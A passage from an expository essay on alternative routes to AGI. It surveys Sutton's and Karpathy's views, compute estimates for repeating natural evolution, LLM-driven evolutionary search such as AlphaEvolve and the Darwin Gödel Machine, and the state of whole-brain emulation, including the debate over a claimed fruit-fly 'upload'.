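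The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik looks instead to childhood. The Humanist Review's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) presents her view through three stories, about a golem, stone soup and a digital child. Gopnik told the Templeton Foundation that the story of the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and escapes its maker's control, misdescribes current systems. She prefers the folk tale in which travellers offer to make soup from a stone, then persuade the villagers to add everything that gives it flavour. In her version the stone is the algorithm, and the public supplies the text, the pictures and the ratings of answers. On this view a language model is a cultural technology, like writing or the library, a theme she also discussed in Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025). It passes on what people have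 found out, whereas children find things out for themselves by experiment.

Astra's play weakens the last contrast, because it worked out the rules of games that nobody had explained to it. In one test that let it run its own code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, extended it to handle combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what it saw. This fits Lake and colleagues' claim that quick learning depends on building models of how things work. It fits less well with the view that engineers must design the model-building in, because Astra came from the scaling route. Gopnik can fairly answer that a child experiments in a world without levels or a winning screen, on problems that nobody set.

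### What it would cost to reproduce them

Copying a circuit requires knowing what it does, and neuroscientists still don't agree on how the cortex changes its connections when it learns. Growth may be easier to copy, because its instructions have to be compact. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit into 750 megabytes. That is far too little to specify each of the brain's hundred trillion or so connections. Erden stresses that the genome encodes processes that build a body, not a blueprint of the result. In one experiment on fruit flies, biologists changed the regulation of eye development and got fairly complete eye-like structures on the wings. A small change in a growth process can therefore have large, orderly effects, and Erden would like AI to have a similar property. But the paper argues by analogy and leaves working methods to other publications, and the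 instructions may be hard to find even though they are short.

The best-known argument that other methods will be cheaper comes from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) claims that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation have beaten methods that exploit human knowledge of the problem. Building in expertise brings a quick improvement, but computation then becomes much cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it does better. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton also tells researchers to stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or other agents, because the world is endlessly complicated and a machine should discover such things itself. This comes close to rejecting the ingredients that Lake and colleagues recommended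 two years earlier.

Vision fits the pattern less well than chess, because the vision systems that prevailed kept convolution, which was inspired by studies of the cat's visual cortex. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* describes a later study of twenty years of papers from a leading vision conference, which found that the field had largely followed Sutton's principles. The study shows what researchers chose to do, but it is weaker evidence about whether other approaches would have worked.

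Critics of imitation also point out that aeroplanes don't flap their wings. Engineers succeeded once they understood lift and had good engines, and a jet now outruns any bird. But the Wright brothers learned from birds too. Wilbur Wright watched buzzards regain their balance by twisting their wing tips, and the brothers built a similar control into their aircraft. They could tell which features mattered because they could test wings in a wind tunnel and measure the lift. AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence with which to judge whether a given feature of the brain is essential, like a wing, or incidental, like feathers. Until they have one, copying the brain risks wasting effort, and how much depends on how many of the copied features turn out to be useless.

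### Sutton, Karpathy and the newborn zebra

Many people at the large laboratories treat *The Bitter Lesson* as a defence of their work. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, describes it as almost scripture among language model builders, who judge an idea by whether it will benefit from more computation. Sutton himself doesn't think language models pass this test, because they depend on large amounts of text that people wrote, which is another way of relying on human knowledge.

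Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people already know, and that future agents should learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his co-founder Khurram Javed hold that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent has to keep correcting its picture of the world. Sutton belongs to neither camp, because he rejects copying the contents of human minds but wants machines to learn as animals do. He has said that researchers who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding intelligence. Developers pursuing the scaling route have moved some way towards his position by adding reinforcement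 learning to pretraining.

Karpathy doubts that animals learn as Sutton suggests. His example is the zebra, which can run soon after birth. It couldn't have learned this by twitching its muscles at random and repeating whatever earned a reward, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* summarizes the reply as saying that animals rely on an outer loop of evolution. Engineers can't feasibly run that loop, and Karpathy regards pretraining on human text as a crude but practical substitute. The result is less like an animal than a ghost, an imperfect imitation of the people who wrote the text. He allows that ghosts may relate to animals as planes do to birds, useful without ever becoming alike. If he is right about the zebra, anyone who wants a machine to learn like a young animal also needs a replacement for what the animal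 has at birth.

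## Evolutionary search

Evolution gave the newborn zebra its skill, so one possible replacement is to run something like natural selection on a computer. An evolutionary algorithm makes many candidate designs, scores them, keeps the better ones and makes altered copies of those. Engineers have used such algorithms since the 1960s on problems ranging from timetables to antenna shapes. Evolutionary search is attractive as a route to AGI because selection might find a working mind without anyone understanding how to design one.

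### A rucksack as an example

Suppose a rucksack can hold 10 kg, and you have a tent (5 kg, worth 8 points), a stove (4 kg, 7 points), a blanket (3 kg, 4 points), a lantern (2 kg, 3 points) and a book (1 kg, 2 points). You want to carry the most points you can. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of four random selections and scores each by its total points, or zero if it weighs over 10 kg. It keeps the best two and makes a copy of each with one item added or removed at random. These four selections form the next round.

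| Round | Contents | Weight | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stove, blanket | 7 kg | 11 | Kept |
| 1 | Tent | 5 kg | 8 | Kept |
| 1 | Lantern, book | 3 kg | 5 | Dropped |
| 1 | Tent, stove, lantern | 11 kg | 0 | Dropped |
| 2 | Tent, stove | 9 kg | 15 | Kept |
| 2 | Stove, blanket, book | 8 kg | 13 | Kept |
| 2 | Stove, blanket | 7 kg | 11 | Dropped |
| 2 | Tent | 5 kg | 8 | Dropped |
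| 3 | Tent, stove, book | 10 kg | 17 | Kept |
| 3 | Stove, blanket, lantern, book | 10 kg | 16 | Kept |
| 3 | Tent, stove | 9 kg | 15 | Dropped |
| 3 | Stove, blanket, book | 8 kg | 13 | Dropped |

The best possible score is 17, so the search has succeeded. It was lucky, since most changes in a real run make a candidate worse. It could also have got stuck. The stove, blanket, lantern and book together score 16, but adding the tent makes the load too heavy and removing anything lowers the score. To reach 17, you have to add the tent and drop both the blanket and the lantern at once. A population made up entirely of that selection would stay there for a long time, so designers of evolutionary algorithms try to keep their populations varied.

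Gradient descent, the method that trains networks on the scaling route, needs a score that changes smoothly with the weights, so that it can work out which way to adjust each one. That doesn't work for choosing what to pack, where you either take a tent or leave it, or for writing a computer program, where one wrong character can stop it from running. An evolutionary algorithm can handle both cases because it needs only a score for each trial, and that score doesn't have to change smoothly. But it learns much less from each trial, since it gets a single number, while gradient descent gets a direction for each of perhaps billions of weights.

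Erden sees a resemblance between gradient descent and evolutionary algorithms. A large network starts with a huge number of random weight patterns, and gradient descent selects among them by strengthening the useful ones and weakening the rest. It adds no new variation afterwards, whereas an evolutionary algorithm does so in every round. Erden also finds most genetic algorithms good at tuning a structure that someone has already specified but poor at inventing new ones; the rucksack program, for example, could never add a sixth item.

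Reinforcement learning also uses scores, but it adjusts a single learner, using a record of its actions to make the successful ones more likely. An evolutionary algorithm keeps or discards whole candidates based on their scores, regardless of how they earned them. Engineers can combine the two by letting evolution vary the learning rule that each candidate uses during its trial.

### What it would cost to repeat natural evolution

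Scoring usually takes the most computation, because a computer has to simulate a candidate brain growing, learning and behaving to find out whether it is any good. Shulman and Bostrom therefore based their estimate of the computation needed to repeat evolution on the number of neurons. They assumed that each of the world's 10^19 insects has the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which is deliberately generous, and multiplied the total by ten to cover all other animals. The result is 10^25 neurons alive at any one time.

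A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations per second of simulated time. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation also has to run a billion times faster than life:

10^25 neurons × 10^3 FLOPS per neuron × 10^9 = 10^37 FLOPS

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS, because nobody knows how much detail the simulation needs. An electrically realistic neuron needs 1.2 million FLOPS, and a model that divides each neuron into compartments needs 1,000 to 10,000 times more, which gives the top of the range. For the bottom, they suggest models that treat whole systems of neurons as units and need 100 to 1,000 times fewer FLOPS than the simple neuron model. With those models, the total is about 10^34 FLOPS, so the published low end is a thousand times lower than their inputs seem to imply.

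Their conclusion that another century of growth would not be enough also fits 10^34 better. Computing power has historically grown tenfold every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century would multiply it by about 10^15 and take the best supercomputer of the time from 10^16 to 10^31 FLOPS. This would just reach the published low end but fall short of the corrected one by a factor of a thousand.

FLOPS measures operations per second, while AI developers describe a training run by its total number of operations, in FLOP. Running at 10^37 FLOPS for a year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, takes about 3 × 10^44 FLOP. The largest published figure for a training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so repeating evolution with simple neurons would take around 6 × 10^17 times as much computation.

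### Cotra's evolution anchor

The best-known later estimate comes from a 2020 draft report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It forecasts when developers will be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains the report's "biological anchors", which use facts about brains and evolution to guess how much computation the training will need. The evolution anchor sets the requirement at all the computation that animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Cotra took the average animal to be about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and multiplied three rough figures:

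10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOPS each × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Both estimates use 10^25, but Shulman and Bostrom counted 10^25 neurons, while Cotra's worms together perform 10^25 operations per second. This difference explains most of the gap between her 10^41 FLOP and their 3 × 10^44. Cotra's figure is still 2 × 10^14 times the largest published training run. She gave this anchor a weight of only 10% in her forecast, and people generally use it as a rough upper bound, on the reasoning that this much computation should be enough if everything cleverer fails.

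This estimate may not be an upper bound, however. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that a simulation of evolution has to compute the animals' environment as well as their neurons. He suggested that the game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOPS, might be near the low end of the computing requirements for an environment, and a whole planet with a detailed atmosphere near the high end. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that the candidates could instead play fairly simple games for a very long time.

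Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected such criticisms. One copy of Minecraft running throughout evolutionary history would add only about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is negligible compared with 10^41, but it couldn't hold 10^21 worms. At 10^4 FLOPS per worm, about 50 million worms would have to share each copy for the worlds to take no more computation than the nervous systems. The size of Sempere's correction therefore depends largely on how many creatures can share a world, which nobody knows.

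At the extreme, Ahuja and Schmidt list an estimate of 10^60 FLOP for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. They also describe an approach by Ege Erdil that starts from the energy the Earth has received from the Sun instead of a simulation. Converting all of that energy into computation at the best efficiency physics allows would yield about 10^45 FLOP. Using the human body's efficiency instead, Ahuja and Schmidt got about 2 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure.

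| Estimate | Total computation | Multiple of the largest published training run |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, solar energy at the body's efficiency | 2 × 10^40 FLOP | 4 × 10^13 |
| Cotra, all nervous systems | 10^41 FLOP | 2 × 10^14 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end recalculated | 3 × 10^41 FLOP | 6 × 10^14 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | 3 × 10^44 FLOP | 6 × 10^17 |
| Erdil, solar energy at the physical limit | 10^45 FLOP | 2 × 10^18 |
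| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | 3 × 10^51 FLOP | 6 × 10^24 |

Computing power has grown faster than Shulman and Bostrom assumed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at Cotra's report, cites growth of about 3.6 times a year in the computation available for training. At that pace, developers would get from the largest published training run to Cotra's evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP in about 26 years. (The Astral Codex Ten piece gives the anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but 10^41 is Cotra's own figure.) This is not a realistic forecast, because much of the growth has come from companies spending more and running their computers for longer, and neither spending nor running time can keep multiplying for decades.

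### What an engineer could leave out

Only a small part of natural selection acted on intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom list many parts of evolution that an engineer could skip. Computers run on electricity, so an engineer wouldn't need to evolve the chemistry that powers a cell. Immune systems and parasites have evolved against each other for hundreds of millions of years, but this has little to do with thinking. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it has no mechanism for predicting a mutation's effect from that of a similar one.

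Natural selection often works against intelligence, even where it is useful to an animal. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and these drawbacks outweigh the benefits for an animal that will probably be eaten young. An engineer could reward intelligence directly, with a series of tests that get gradually harder, and could step in when the population gets stuck. The tests might also take much less computation than simulating a lifetime in a realistic world. Some sceptics think that general intelligence can evolve only in surroundings like those of our ancestors. Shulman and Bostrom find this unlikely. They also rule out replacing a simulated world with robots in the real one, because important stages of evolution might then take millions of years.

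They say the total saving could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" (factors of ten). An engineer starting from 3 × 10^44 FLOP would have to save about 18 orders of magnitude to match the largest published training run. A saving of 5 would leave the project hopeless, while a saving of 25 would let it use far less compute than that run.

It is hard to estimate how much computation an evolutionary search would need, because evolution has produced human intelligence only once that we know of, and we have no record of how much of the selection contributed to it. Some of the selection that seems wasteful may have been necessary. Competition between animals, for example, may be what made intelligence useful, because it helped them outwit their rivals. And if evolution needed extraordinary luck, engineers might have to repeat the whole process many times.

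### Evolving the tasks along with the agents

A fixed test can also stall the search. If it is too hard, every candidate scores zero and there is no basis for selecting among them, and if it is too easy, progress stops once the population passes it. Natural evolution had no fixed test, because each new species changed the conditions in which the others lived. Researchers on open-ended search try to reproduce this, aiming for a process that keeps producing new things worth learning from.

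In 2019 the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed what he called AI-generating algorithms. He thought researchers who designed the parts of an intelligent machine by hand would have trouble finding them all and fitting them together. He wanted to automate the search for network designs and learning rules, as well as the creation of the environments in which the learners train.

POET, a system Clune helped build that appeared in the same year, showed how the environments could evolve. Its agents were simple two-legged figures that had to walk across an obstacle course. POET began with an easy course and repeatedly made altered copies of its courses, with wider gaps, taller stumps or rougher ground. It kept a new course only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers and differed enough from existing courses. Each course had its own walker, and from time to time POET tried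 walkers on one another's courses and let a better one take over. Some walkers used skills learned on other courses to cross ones that defeated walkers trained there from the start.

POET's world contained only a few kinds of obstacle, so it could not keep producing interesting courses indefinitely. A computer can easily generate endless new tasks, but most are pointless variations, and it is difficult to write a rule that identifies the interesting ones. According to the history in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), researchers turned to language models. OMNI and OMNI-EPIC used them to steer the search toward what people find interesting. Evolution through Large Models used a model trained on code to propose the mutations, an approach that has become the most productive form of evolutionary search.

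### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, which evolves computer programs using a language model in place of random mutation, on 14 May 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. A person supplies instructions, an initial program and an evaluator, a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then selects earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt, and the language model suggests changes to the code. The evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the best working ones go into the database.

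To avoid the trap in the rucksack example, AlphaEvolve can divide its population into "islands" that evolve mostly apart. It can also use MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one, even if some score worse than the overall leader.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. The DeepMind researcher Matej Balog told VentureBeat that this was the first improvement on Strassen in that setting (*Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*). Graphcore Research's *AlphaEvolve* also reports practical gains, including a scheduling rule that saves 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres and a 23% speed-up of one piece of the code behind its Gemini models.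 Google has since turned AlphaEvolve into a product, which became generally available in July 2026 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, updated post).

The evaluator is the main limit. Like reinforcement learning, AlphaEvolve does best on problems whose answers a program can check, and hardly any of a historian's or a nurse's work fits that description. Even in mathematics, a good evaluator is hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts worked for many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. People therefore still do much of the work of defining success, which natural evolution did not require.

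Other groups have built their own versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Most of these systems store programs and their scores but not the ideas behind them, so *SeaEvo* (2026) evolves written descriptions of strategies alongside the code.

Some recent work raises doubts about how much the evolutionary part contributes. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026), a single short script broke ten records for fitting circles into a space, for a total of $28. Each round, it made one call to a language model to improve the best program so far, and it kept no database of earlier programs. This is still variation and selection, but without a population, and circle packing is one narrow problem. Researchers also disagree about how to compare such methods fairly, as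 titles like *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) and *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) suggest. A method that generates ten times as much text has many more chances to find a good program by luck, so a higher score doesn't show that it searches better.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve improves programs that solve a given problem. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, with Clune as one of the senior researchers) applied the same idea to the program that makes the improvements. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for an AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. In practice, hardly any useful change can be proved beneficial, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries each change and measures the result.

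The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with software that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance of selection. The parent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. A mediocre agent can therefore become the ancestor of a good one many rounds later.

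After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs, and a step in which they review one another's solutions. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and another that kept no archive and always built on the latest agent. Both did worse, and their results support keeping a varied population more strongly than the circle-packing script counts against it.

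The search chose among agents by their scores on these benchmarks, so part of the improvement may be specific to the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues partly answer this by showing that the new features also helped on other tasks and with other language models. A more basic limit is that the language model never changed. The agents also could not alter the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. The experiment also rests on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming tasks gets better at improving itself, which is reasonable as long as self-improvement consists of editing code.

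Later systems loosen some of these restrictions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, which helps when a weak agent has promising offspring. Live-SWE-Agent, described in the same survey, builds itself new tools while working on a problem. Hyperagents, from 2026, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits it with gains in more than one field.

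### Whether this is still a separate route

The Darwin Gödel Machine needed 80 new agents, while one very rough estimate that Shulman and Bostrom cite puts the number of creatures that have ever lived on Earth at between 10^30 and 10^40. The tasks are hardly comparable, but the machine needed so few agents mostly because it used a language model to produce mutations. The model was trained on enormous amounts of human code, so its mutations are educated guesses, and it rarely repeats the ones that are bound to fail. It removes several of the inefficiencies on Shulman and Bostrom's list because it has already learned from intelligent people.

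That makes it hard to call these systems a separate route, and for now they are best seen as part of the scaling route. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve makes its discoveries without further training, using the coding and reasoning abilities the model already has. Graphcore Research's summary adds that the model's quality was one of the most important factors in AlphaEvolve's results. Selection does contribute something, since nobody had written down the 48-step multiplication for the model to copy. But the general abilities come from pretraining, and a better model from the scaling route makes the evolutionary search better. AlphaEvolve has in turn made Gemini's training more efficient.

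Evolutionary search could become more independent if it worked on the learning process itself. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train new models, but they left this out because of the compute required. Training eighty variants, each as large as the largest published training run, would take about 4 × 10^28 FLOP. That is far less than any estimate for repeating natural evolution, but about 80 times more than anyone is known to have used on a single model. A search that began without human data would have to find a mind, or at least a learner, from scratch, so the estimates for repeating evolution would still apply. The search would have less to find if it looked only for the starting state and learning rules of a system that then developed through its own experience.

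## Whole-brain emulation

Whole-brain emulation would avoid evolution's long search by copying an existing mind. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, build a computer model of it and run the model. A good enough copy of a human brain could learn and do whatever its original could, so it would be an AGI. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for this in 2008, when the only animal with a complete wiring diagram was the tiny worm *C. elegans*. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the progress since then and estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

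### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues take their main distinction, between simulation and emulation, from the roadmap. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original system from the same inputs, by whatever internal process. An emulation produces them by going through the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style well, but if you ask about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain.

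The virtual fly in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* is also a simulation. It walks and flies realistically because researchers trained an artificial network on the movements of real flies, without copying any fly's brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole-brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. To count as a minimal emulation, it also needs an accurate connectome (the map of neurons and the synapses between them), different cell types, and a time resolution fine enough to follow spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. A model can meet these conditions and still behave wrongly, so researchers must measure its accuracy separately.

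In *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay based on the report, Schons sets a stricter standard that also requires modulatory systems, such as hormones, and plasticity, which means that activity changes the connections. No existing model meets this standard. Plasticity is essential for AGI, because a copied person whose connections never changed might hold a conversation but couldn't learn a new trade.

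### From a living brain to a running model

Researchers have to record the brain's activity first, because mapping the wiring destroys the brain. One method uses neurons genetically engineered to glow when active, so a microscope can film many thousands at once. The film often has only 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to detect single spikes in many kinds of neuron. Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond, but usually in no more than a few thousand neurons, and they damage the tissue they pass through. Neither method shows which neuron made another one fire. To find out, experimenters use light to switch chosen neurons on or off and watch what changes.

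After the animal dies, technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two neurons together, and people have to find and correct these mistakes. Schons estimates that this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit-fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches.

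The finished connectome shows which neurons connect and by how many synapses. To run it, a computer also needs a rule for how each neuron responds to its inputs. The usual simple choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which has a single voltage V. Between spikes the voltage follows the equation

τ × dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + I

Here I is the combined effect of the inputs, V_rest is the voltage without input, and τ sets how quickly V responds. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and V drops back.

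Even with a perfect scan of a brain, a computer could not simulate it without rules for how its neurons respond to input. Suppose a neuron rests at −50 millivolts and fires at −45. A steady input that raises it by 4 millivolts leaves it silent. If the same synapses were 50% stronger, the input would raise it by 6 millivolts and the neuron would fire repeatedly. The two neurons could look the same in the scan. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists what a connectome leaves out, including the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Electron microscopes also reveal little about the molecules that determine these properties.

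If researchers have recordings, they can adjust the model's unknown values until its neurons fire as the real ones did. Otherwise they must guess the values from structure or use measurements from other animals. A model that learns also needs rules for how synapses strengthen, weaken, form and disappear over hours or days.

The last step is to give the model a body, simulated or robotic. Signals from the body's senses drive the model, the model's output moves the body, and the movement changes what the body senses next. Researchers can then compare the model's behaviour with the animal's, and its activity with recordings they didn't use to fit it. A mismatch shows that the model is missing something, but often doesn't show what is missing.

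### From worms to people

| Organism | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps | About half | Basic movement in a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brains scanned, tracing unfinished | About 80% | Some eye and swimming responses |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain, 166,700 with the nerve cord | Complete for both sexes' brains | Tens of thousands | Whole brain, with very simple neurons |
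| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny clinical samples | Human-sized networks with guessed wiring |

Critics often point to the worm C. elegans. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, but forty years later nobody has faithfully emulated its 302 neurons. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record. Its head swings nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, and its body twists into shapes that no current tracking software can follow. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in a worm held still and less than a third in one that moves freely. This is a fair explanation, but it implies that a complete wiring diagram is not enough, which is the critics' main point.

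The zebrafish may soon provide a better test. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva as it performed behavioural tasks, then scanned its brain. Such data can show how a neuron's structure relates to what it does. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the team expected to finish the connectome in 2026. In September, Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* still listed the larval zebrafish brain among those scientists aim to map.

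The largest complete connectome is that of a male fruit fly. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that mapping it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with AI doing much of the tracing. It is the first connectome to include a fly's brain and nerve cord joined through an intact neck, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs.

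Researchers have mapped only small pieces of mammalian brains. The mouse sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and proofreaders have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample, they have fully checked 104 of about 16,000 neurons. The Allen Institute, which helped produce the mouse map, describes a model of 230,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, or about 0.3% of the animal's neurons.

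Recording is further behind than mapping. At best, microscopes now film a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, or 2 × 10^7 measurements a second. Schons assumes that an emulation needs 200 measurements a second from every neuron. A mouse brain would then need 1.4 × 10^10 measurements a second, 700 times the present rate, and a human brain 1.7 × 10^13, about 860,000 times the present rate. Recording also has to be done in a living brain, and light doesn't reach far into tissue, whereas mapping uses a dead brain, which technicians can take years to slice.

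Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. They propose studying small animals to learn how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules, then applying the result to mammals. Most of the plan for human emulation depends on this step, and nobody has yet shown that it works, even in a fly.

### The fly model and the "upload"

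In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a working model of the whole fruit-fly brain, with roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. It was strikingly crude. Every neuron was a leaky integrate-and-fire unit with the same threshold, timing and other settings. The team set the strength of each connection as

strength = k × number of synapses × (+1 if excitatory, −1 if inhibitory)

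with one constant k for the entire brain, which they found by trial and error. They inferred the plus and minus signs from the chemical that each neuron appeared to release.

When the team switched on the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the model to the neurons that control feeding. Stimulating touch neurons in the antennae activated the circuit for grooming. The model's predictions about which neurons would respond matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, so in a fly the wiring alone determines much of what the brain does. That may be less true of mammals. Mineault notes that flies' brains are all wired in much the same way, whereas learning shapes much more of what a mammal's cortex does.

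The model left out hormones, hunger, learning and the shapes of the neurons. A hungry fly and a full one react differently to sugar, but the model would not reproduce this difference. Schons adds that most of the virtual brain was silenced so that it wouldn't interfere with the feeding response.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked about, groomed itself and ate. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on X: "We've uploaded a fruit fly." He also claimed 91% behavioural accuracy, according to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026). Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days after his post, is much more modest. Shiu, who was on the team, also co-wrote the 2025 report with four others.

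Eon connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds the program turns events such as a leg touching sugar into activity in the matching sensory neurons. It runs the brain model, reads a few of the more than a thousand neurons that normally carry commands to a fly's body, and instructs the virtual fly to go forward, turn, groom or feed. The leg movements come from controllers that engineers had trained beforehand to imitate real flies. Eon chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and it admits that the visual activity in the video was "decorative" and had little effect on behaviour.

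*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a detailed critique from the same month, argues that the body model produced most of the behavior, since a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced nearly the same video. The brain model may have been doing something fly-like, but the demonstration couldn't show it. The critique accepts that joining the two models was useful engineering but objects to the word "upload", which implies that the fly itself now exists in the computer. Carboncopies, an organization that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for careful definitions and agreed criteria of success, since astonishing claims in viral posts bypass the usual scientific checks.

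Researchers at the University of Washington made the same point in *The digital sphinx*. They used a model based on the worm's connectome to control a virtual fly's body, and trained a network between the two by reinforcement learning. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. So a virtual animal can move convincingly with the wrong brain if something trainable connects the brain to the muscles.

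The experiment isn't a direct test of Eon's system, which used hand-picked links instead of a trained network. The paper's reviewers also found weaknesses. One wanted the team to shuffle the worm's connections at random and see whether the fly still walked, which would show whether the wiring mattered. Another pointed out that worms crawl using rhythmic signals, and that the network may have found and used a real rhythm. The shuffling test would be just as informative for Eon's fly.

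After the male fly connectome was released in September, amateurs shared demonstrations in which fly brains apparently played video games and steered robots. Mineault looked at those with published code and found that most didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one, in which a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said that it worked on a single song and made little use of what the fly saw. The new map does fill an important gap by including the nerve cord, which turns a command to walk into coordinated leg movements. Eon's fly had no nerve cord, but future models can include it.

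### What a mouse or a human would cost

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron, and at that price a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion.

Schons cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, which estimates that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. Schons himself estimates that proofreading a rodent neuron costs about $1,000, which would bring the total for proofreading to $70 billion.

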